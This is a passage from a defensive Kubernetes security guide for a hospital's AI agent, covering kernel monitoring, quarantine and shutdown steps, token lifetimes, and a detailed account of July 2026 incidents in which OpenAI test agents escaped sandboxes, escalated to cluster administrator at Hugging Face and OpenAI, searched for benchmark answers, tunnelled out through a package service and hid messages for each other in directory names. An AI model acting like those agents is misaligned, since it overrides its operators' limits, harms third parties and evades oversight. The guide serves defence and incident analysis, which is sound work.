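Falco and Tetragon are open-source tools that monitor running programs. Both can use eBPF, a way to run small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel. When a program in a pod starts another program, opens a file or connects to an address, the kernel reports the event with the process and pod involved. Falco compares events with rules and raises alerts, for example when a shell starts in a container that never needs one. Tetragon can also kill the process or make the operation fail.

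| Event | What a kernel monitor can do | Use in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A program starts | Report or block it | No shell may start in the agent's pod |
| A program opens a file | Report or block it | Only the proxy may read the proxy's token |
| A program opens a connection | Report or block it | The search index may not call out |
| A program looks up a name | Report it, and in some tools block it | An alert on lookups of unknown domains |

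The monitor has to be outside the agent's reach. Bugwadia argues that a compromised workload can stall or bypass a monitor that runs beside it, such as a sidecar, but not one in the kernel. He sells a kernel monitor, but his reasoning is sound as long as the kernel is intact. An attacker who takes over the node can switch the monitor off, so it should send alerts to a system outside the cluster, and few people should be able to edit its rules. Until an administrator turns on blocking, his product only records what it would have blocked, which is a sensible way to introduce any such tool.

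Sample rules need changes before they protect the hospital. Podala Narasimha gives a Tetragon rule that kills any process in a sandbox that opens a service account token. The rule covers the default token's directory, so it would miss the hospital's tokens, which are mounted in `/var/run/secrets/tokens`. It may also fail under gVisor, because the Sentry handles the program's file operations, and any that reach the node's kernel come from the Sentry or its helper. Kata keeps file operations inside the virtual machine, hidden from the node's kernel. gVisor can itself report a program's actions to an outside monitor. Whichever tool the hospital chooses, an engineer should try a forbidden action inside the sandbox and check whether an alert arrives.

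A kernel monitor also can't show why a process took an action. If the agent's process has to read a token for its normal work, a read caused by a planted instruction produces the same kernel event. A request for the wrong patient's data looks like any other encrypted traffic.

### Shut the agent down

If an alert at 10:00 suggests that an attacker controls the agent, the hospital should shut the agent down in an order that limits the damage at each step.

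#### 1. Cut its traffic

Podala Narasimha recommends a quarantine network policy. An ordinary network policy would do nothing here, because it can't cancel the agent's existing permissions. The common alternative of relabelling the pod fails too, since the hospital's admission rule blocks it. Cilium offers deny rules that override permissions:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
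metadata:
  name: quarantine-agent
  namespace: discharge
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: agent}
  ingressDeny:
  - fromEntities: ["all"]
  egressDeny:
  - toEntities: ["all"]
```

With another plugin, the engineer can delete the agent's own policy so that only `refuse-all` applies. The engineer has to first pause any tool that restores policies from a repository. Existing connections may stay open after either change, depending on the plugin.

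#### 2. Revoke its permissions and cloud bindings

The network rule stops the pod but not a thief who has copied its credentials to another machine. The engineer therefore:

- removes the agent from the mesh rules of the services it calls, because a stolen mesh certificate may stay valid for hours
- blocks it from exchanging tokens at the identity provider
- deletes its RBAC bindings
- deletes its cloud binding, and removes the permissions from the cloud role so that credentials already issued lose them too
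- deletes its service account

The discharge agent has no RBAC or cloud permissions, but the same procedure must also work for the records server, which has a cloud role. RBAC bindings are especially important if the attacker has a client certificate for the API server, because Kubernetes can't revoke those certificates.

Deleting the service account makes the API server reject all the account's tokens and any new pods that name the account. Kubernetes cannot revoke a single token because it keeps no central list of the tokens it has issued.

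#### 3. End its gateway sessions

The gateway stops accepting calls from the agent, closes open streams, and discards approvals and calls that are waiting for a doctor. It also deletes the agent's SandboxClaims, which stops any model-written code still running. The final token for the records server expires within a minute.

#### 4. Stop the pods and whatever would recreate them

If the engineer deletes only the pod, its Deployment will try to replace it. Other programs can bring workloads back as well:

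| What recreates the workload | What to do |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Scale it to zero |
| Autoscaler | Delete it before scaling the Deployment |
| Sandbox warm pool | Set its size to zero |
| CronJob | Suspend it |
| Deployment tool | Keep it paused until the investigation ends |
| Static pod file | Remove the file from the node |

Stopping a pod destroys its memory, which may contain the planted text or the attacker's program. The traffic is already cut, so the engineer has a few minutes to save logs and files before stopping the pod. Kubernetes 1.37 added an alpha feature that saves the state of a whole pod, but it works only if the container runtime supports it. The saved state may contain tokens and patient data.

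Podala Narasimha wants all of this to be a single, rehearsed action. The hospital can put the steps in a script that two administrators can start from outside the cluster. They should run a drill on the test cluster, perhaps twice a year, and measure the time from the command to the last successful call. The drill should include calls made with a copied token as well as calls from the agent itself.

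### How long a copied token survives

Suppose a thief copied a service account token issued at 10:00 for 3,600 seconds, and an engineer deletes the pod at 10:05. Whether the token still works after that depends on how the called service checks it.

A service that verifies the signature itself accepts the token until it expires at 11:00, 55 minutes after the engineer acted.

A service that checks the token with the API server through TokenReview refuses it much sooner. The API server rejects the token as soon as the pod object is gone. If the object remains, for instance after a node failure, the API server rejects the token 60 seconds after the pod's deletion timestamp. That timestamp includes the time Kubernetes gives the pod to finish its work, 30 seconds by default. With that default, the API server rejects the token by 10:06:30 at the latest (10:05:00 + 30 s + 60 s).

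| | Token for 3,600 seconds | Token for 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Expires | 11:00 | 10:10 |
| Service that verifies the signature itself | Accepts it for 55 more minutes | Accepts it for 5 more minutes |
| Service that asks the API server | Refuses it by 10:06:30 | Refuses it by 10:06:30 |

A service that caches the API server's answers may take longer by the duration of its cache, and a pod with a longer shutdown period may also take longer. If the pod has five minutes to finish, the limit becomes 10:11, after the shorter-lived token has expired.

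How long a token keeps working also depends on when the deletion happens. The kubelet renews tokens early, so the newest copy normally has between a fifth and all of its lifetime left. With local checks, the 60-minute token therefore works for another 12 to 60 minutes after deletion, and the 10-minute token for another 2 to 10 minutes.

The default token is much worse because of its one-year extension. A service that verified it locally and allowed the API server's audience could keep accepting it until October 2027, after the pod was deleted.

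The hospital's model server verifies tokens itself, so deleting the agent's pod or service account doesn't stop someone from using a copied token. The engineer can block the token by removing the agent from the mesh rule. Replacing the cluster's signing key would also work once every service stopped trusting the old key, but it would invalidate every other workload's tokens too.

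## What the July 2026 intrusions showed about cluster controls

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator rights in Kubernetes clusters at Hugging Face (between 11 and 13 July) and at OpenAI itself (on 19 July). The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can attack software, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products use. The agents looked for the answers to the tasks instead of solving them as intended, and they inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for the public, might store those answers.

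The agents first got into both companies through software flaws. Most of what they then did inside the clusters depended on credentials and permissions that the API servers accepted as valid and that cluster administrators can change.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, including 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI's August technical report says the intrusion affected 41 workers (the programs that process uploaded datasets) and that the agents went from running code in one pod to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Delinea, which sells access-management software, reports in *Every credential was a read* (2026) that only 271 of the actions belonged to the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems.

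### Where the two accounts differ

Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a detailed timeline on 27 July. Its account and OpenAI's agree on the main events but not on the access the agents gained:

| Question | Hugging Face's timeline, as Delinea and noze report it | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| How many clusters did the agents administer? | Two within one second, then most of the others that accepted the same credential | One in one passage, "multiple" in another |
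| What could they do there? | Anything an administrator can | "Read-only inventory" in one passage, but agents also created pods in two connected clusters |
| How did they gain root on a node? | By creating a privileged pod | By entering a privileged workload that was already running |
| Which identity read the connector's credential? | Tokens for other service accounts, together with root on a node | The service account of a compromised worker |
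| What did they read with forged Hugging Face tokens? | Only their own private datasets | A private 731 MB benchmark file in a user's account |

Several of these statements could be true at once, because many agents worked in parallel and each company reconstructed events from different logs. "Read-only" may describe how the agents used the connector's credential rather than what the credential allowed. An administrator planning repairs should assume the wider access.

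The two accounts also give different times. OpenAI dates the first command on a worker to 16:07 UTC on 11 July, but according to Delinea's summary, an agent read a worker pod's token at 10:10 that day.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each investigated their own systems, and outside reviewers checked only part of what happened. Redwood Research and the evaluation organisation METR reviewed the agents' behaviour, but their review did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's planned repairs. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, according to METR (2026). The reviewers took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free API credits. At the end of July, noze still listed independent forensic confirmation of Hugging Face's account as missing.

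The two accounts corroborate each other on some points. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response. Hugging Face had also seen the host name of OpenAI's package service in its investigation. Both companies admit mistakes they had reason to play down. This is good evidence that the permissions described below were enough for an intrusion. We can't infer from it how common such intrusions are or how much each control reduces the risk, because there was no comparable cluster with different settings.

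### The credentials that Hugging Face's clusters accepted

Delinea breaks the escalation into 12 steps, ten of which consisted of reading something the agents could already reach. These mattered most for the cluster:

1. The worker pod's environment contained cloud keys and a database password with no expiry date. The password later opened an internal database, which the agents read but did not change.
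2. The pod could reach the cloud's metadata service and obtain the node's credentials. The API server then accepted the agent as the node.
3. Under the node's identity, the agent requested tokens for the storage driver, the software that attaches disks to pods. These tokens were valid for 24 hours.
4. The storage driver's ClusterRole allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no admission policy rejected privileged ones. At 19:53 UTC on 11 July, an agent created a privileged pod with the node's files mounted.
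5. Between 20:23 and 21:32, the agents read the cluster's Secrets, including one object with 136 keys.
6. One of those keys belonged to an internal connector that gave access to many clusters. At 22:43, it made an agent administrator of two of them.

By then, the intruders had also become harder to remove. Their privileged pods had spread to eleven nodes and replaced themselves, so deleting the pods alone would not have stopped them, as trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* notes.

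The connector's credential was so powerful because Hugging Face had bound its identity to `system:masters`, a built-in group whose members bypass RBAC, so an administrator can't limit them by deleting a RoleBinding. Admission rules still apply to the group, but its members can delete any rules that the API server doesn't load from files.

Hugging Face also used the same connector credential on all its clusters, so the theft of one copy exposed every cluster. Delinea adds that because the credential was shared, log entries couldn't show which cluster's copy someone had used.

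### Which control would have refused each grant

The second and third columns are inferences from the published sequence. Neither company has reported a test of these alternatives.

| Grant | Control that would have refused it | Would that control alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The node's identity could request tokens for the storage driver's accounts | A block on the metadata service, so that code in a pod can't obtain the node's identity | Perhaps, on Hugging Face's account. No, on OpenAI's, if the worker's own token could read the connector's credential |
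| The storage driver could create pods in every namespace | A ClusterRole without that permission | No. OpenAI reports that an agent gained root through a privileged workload that was already running |
| The cluster admitted privileged pods and mounts of the node's directories | Pod Security Admission or an admission policy across the cluster | No. An ordinary pod can still run under another service account and mount Secrets from its namespace |
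| The agents' tokens could read a Secret with 136 keys | Permission to read only named Secrets, and a separate Secret for each workload | Probably not. Root on a node also exposes the Secrets mounted in that node's pods |
| One connector credential worked on many clusters and belonged to `system:masters` | A separate credential for each cluster, with a narrow role | Not for the first cluster, but it would probably have stopped the spread to the others by this route |

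Administrators can't forbid nodes from requesting tokens, because kubelets depend on those requests. Storage drivers commonly run a pod on every node, so an attacker who controls a node can usually make a legitimate request for the driver's token. Administrators therefore have to block pods' access to the node's identity and give the driver's account fewer rights.

The admission rule is also hard to apply everywhere because storage drivers often need privileged pods. Administrators therefore exempt the drivers' namespaces, and an intruder who can create pods in any namespace would choose an exempt one. An admission policy for those namespaces could close this gap by accepting new pods only from the controllers that normally create them, but RBAC would also have to limit who can change the objects those controllers act on.

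If an organisation can fix only one of these grants first, the connector is the best one to choose, because it turned the loss of one cluster into the loss of many. The other four put only one cluster at risk. A list of RBAC bindings won't show everyone with this power. The administrator also has to check client certificates and the cloud provider's identity mapping, since both can make a workload or person a member of `system:masters`.

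The storage driver is easier to check. With the name of its service account filled in, these commands test its rights across the cluster:

```
kubectl auth can-i create pods -A --as=system:serviceaccount:kube-system:storage-driver
kubectl auth can-i get secrets -A --as=system:serviceaccount:kube-system:storage-driver
```

Both commands should return `no`. Some drivers need passwords for the storage system, but a Role can limit them to the Secrets that hold those passwords. The same commands work for the hospital's log collectors and network plugin.

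### Administrator rights in OpenAI's own cluster

OpenAI's test containers fetched software libraries from Artifactory, a package service OpenAI hosted itself. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found a signing key for this service that earlier agents had left in storage anyone could read. Artifactory still accepted tokens signed with the key. Agents had first stolen a signing key from the service on 13 July, so the key probably stayed valid for six days after the theft.

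The access spread from the package service to the managed Kubernetes cluster it ran on:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related calls |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets management service |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root on a node |
| 16:35 | They use tokens for Kubernetes controllers to create a privileged pod |
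| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluation |

The agents took 36 minutes to get from root on one node to a privileged pod. OpenAI confirms that they became cluster administrators but doesn't specify which role let them obtain the controllers' tokens, so its account supports less detailed conclusions than Hugging Face's. Still, in both clusters, an intruder used one identity to obtain tokens for another with more rights, and the API server then admitted a privileged pod.

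The agents also used cloud credentials to create public load balancers, which may have exposed some internal services to the internet. Those requests went to the cloud provider, where the cluster's RBAC rules don't apply, so the cloud role has to deny them.

### The package service as a route to the internet

OpenAI had not given the test containers direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, which fetched packages from outside. As with any package mirror, a network policy that allowed both connections could not have blocked this indirect route.

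On 9 July, an agent that had escaped its container and gained root in the surrounding virtual machine tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked the direct connection, but the agent went through Artifactory instead.

Closing the known routes to the internet did not stop agents for long. Agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the vulnerable paths and removed a credential that many workloads had shared. The rebuilt service went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached an outside website through it at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

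The package service also connected workloads that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. In May, agents began using the shared credential to leave notes for each other in Artifactory, without exploiting a software flaw. After the rebuild, they put messages in directory names. Later, they exchanged stolen credentials there, so one agent's discovery became available to others. A rule that restricts file contents won't prevent such messages if callers can still choose directory names.

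An egress rule that let Artifactory contact only approved package registries would have blocked many destinations, though this too is an inference. Agents could still have used the approved registries, some of which accept uploads from anyone. A safer package service contains only packages engineers copied in advance, makes no outside requests on a caller's behalf, and gives callers no write access.

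Hugging Face had a similar opening. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the outside machine the agents worked from had no direct network path to its cluster. The agents entered through the dataset processor, which had to accept files from the public. The hospital's records server is exposed in the same way through referral letters from outside, so it should have only the cluster permissions its work requires.

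### What the controls refused

Some rules held without anyone having to react:

| Attempt | What refused it |
|---|---|
| List objects across Hugging Face's cluster and read Secrets with a node's temporary credentials | The API server's authorisation rules |
| 84 operations on Hugging Face's credential store and cluster keys | Missing permissions |
| Change cloud resources under the node's role | The role's policy |
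| Connect to Hugging Face's main production database | A private network link and a list of permitted addresses |
| Compromise Hugging Face's build pipeline | Rules on what the pipeline may execute |
| Connect directly from an OpenAI test machine to the internet | Outbound network controls |

The denials in the first row show that narrow permissions can contain one agent without containing the whole attack. The authorisation rules correctly refused broader access to a GPT-5.6 Sol agent, which could read only its node and the worker's pod there. An agent running the internal research model got further on the same platform because it obtained tokens for other accounts.

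The agents sent their destructive cloud requests as dry runs, which test a permission without changing anything. The refusals prove that the role lacked those permissions. But the agents were only mapping what they could do, so the missing permissions may not have prevented any damage.

Detection worked less reliably. Hugging Face's security tools connected the signals of an attack but rated the alert too low to page the on-call team. OpenAI received an alert about the agents on 27 June, eleven days before the rebuilt service gave them internet access. Its responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and Artifactory, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

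### The repairs

Both companies changed permissions, networks and procedures at once:

| Weakness | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pods with too much access to the node | Stricter admission controls, and no pod may reach the metadata service | Small virtual machines for all workloads in the research container service |
| Powerful or shared credentials | Replaced credentials across its infrastructure, extended workload identity, and shut down the connector to rebuild it | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
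| Routes out of the sandbox | Tighter checks on where a token is used from | Denied all outgoing traffic at first, and removed Artifactory from the research container service |
| Possible hidden access | Rebuilt the compromised nodes and one core cluster | Began to rebuild the compromised cluster, its database and its storage |
| Slow response | Serious alerts now page someone within minutes | A goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes, and tools to stop evaluations by type |

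Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions the stricter admission controls and rebuilt nodes, and Delinea lists most of the other changes. The list doesn't specify whether the new connector will have a separate credential for each cluster. The connector would need separate credentials, each with a role outside `system:masters`, to remove the weakness that the agents used.

Hugging Face replaced credentials even on clusters that the agents never accessed. Delinea explains that this was reasonable because when long-lived credentials work in many places, nobody can prove which systems an intruder did not reach. Short-lived credentials for single services would make the next cleanup smaller. Delinea sells products for this purpose, but OpenAI's experience with the leftover signing key supports its argument.

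Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down its container service on 20 July and later resumed some training workloads under tighter security. OpenAI now sets outgoing access by workload type. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service, and can use only cached web content when a task needs it. Other research workloads need case-by-case approval before the service can fetch live pages for them. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster each enforce their own network restrictions, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop a compromised workload from changing them.

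After an incident, the hospital could follow the same order and restore one connection at a time, each with a stated reason. An engineer who instead starts from the old rules and removes the suspicious ones will probably keep an indirect route that nobody has noticed.

Neither company's report includes a test of the repaired clusters against the same agents. The repairs are sensible responses to known weaknesses, but no one has published a measurement of how well they work.

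### Overlapping controls

OpenAI concludes that every security objective needs several independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once.

The incidents support the recommendation better than they support that argument. At Hugging Face, the agents got past the controls one after another over two and a half days. Each layer delayed them and made some of their attempts fail, but they could keep what they had gained and return later. Extra layers help most if somebody responds during the delay. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began to stop the evaluation more than five and a half hours after the first alert, and the agents became cluster administrators during that time.

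Independent layers of defense are also difficult to achieve. The 956 secrets that the agents read at OpenAI included credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder might be able to use these to interfere with intrusion detection, though OpenAI doesn't report that the agents did so. In the hospital, the network plugin, the mesh proxies and the kernel monitor on a node count as only one layer against an attacker who controls that node's kernel. The identity provider and an audit log on another system are more independent because root access on the node doesn't give control of them.

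SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives a more conservative account of the same events. It finds that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were not, and recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. Hugging Face largely agrees, saying that a capable human attacker could have exploited the same flaws (reprinted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* on the link blog skybrian).

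The two readings lead to different priorities. If the weaknesses were ordinary, an organisation should first remove excess permissions, because adding a second control over a shared administrator credential leaves that credential in place. OpenAI's advice becomes more important afterwards, when the remaining risk comes from unknown flaws. Under both readings, ordinary weaknesses do more harm to defenders because automated attackers can test so many paths, as Hugging Face observes in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Administrators should therefore reconsider accepting a minor weakness on the assumption that nobody would bother to combine it with four others.

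### OpenAI's finding on model-side safeguards

OpenAI also tested whether its products' safeguards would have changed the agents' behaviour. After the incident, it created an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the production system prompt and harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) could reduce this behaviour more than a hundredfold. OpenAI attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to Codex, its coding product, in another. It does not report the number of runs, the absolute rates or a margin of error.

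The absolute rate matters because so many agents were running. Redwood Research counts roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has the same chance of attacking outside infrastructure. With invented starting rates, a hundredfold reduction has these effects:

| Rate without the safeguards | Rate with them | Chance that at least one of 1,200 agents still does it |
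|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 70% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 11% |

In July, a single agent could share its discoveries with the rest, so one exception might have been enough to start an attack. Reducing exceptions a hundredfold would still help, because fewer agents would look for weaknesses or join an attack, and the remaining cases could be easier to notice.

OpenAI also reports that a second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested. It says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its detection methods after it knew what to look for, so neither result shows how well those methods would detect an unfamiliar kind of attack.

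These safeguards protect others only when the organisation running the agent uses them. Hugging Face did not control the prompt or harness of the agents that attacked it, and a criminal would leave such safeguards out. OpenAI deliberately omitted its production safeguards because the evaluation was meant to measure what the models could do without them. In such tests, the sandbox and the surrounding cluster have to contain the agent without relying on the prompt.
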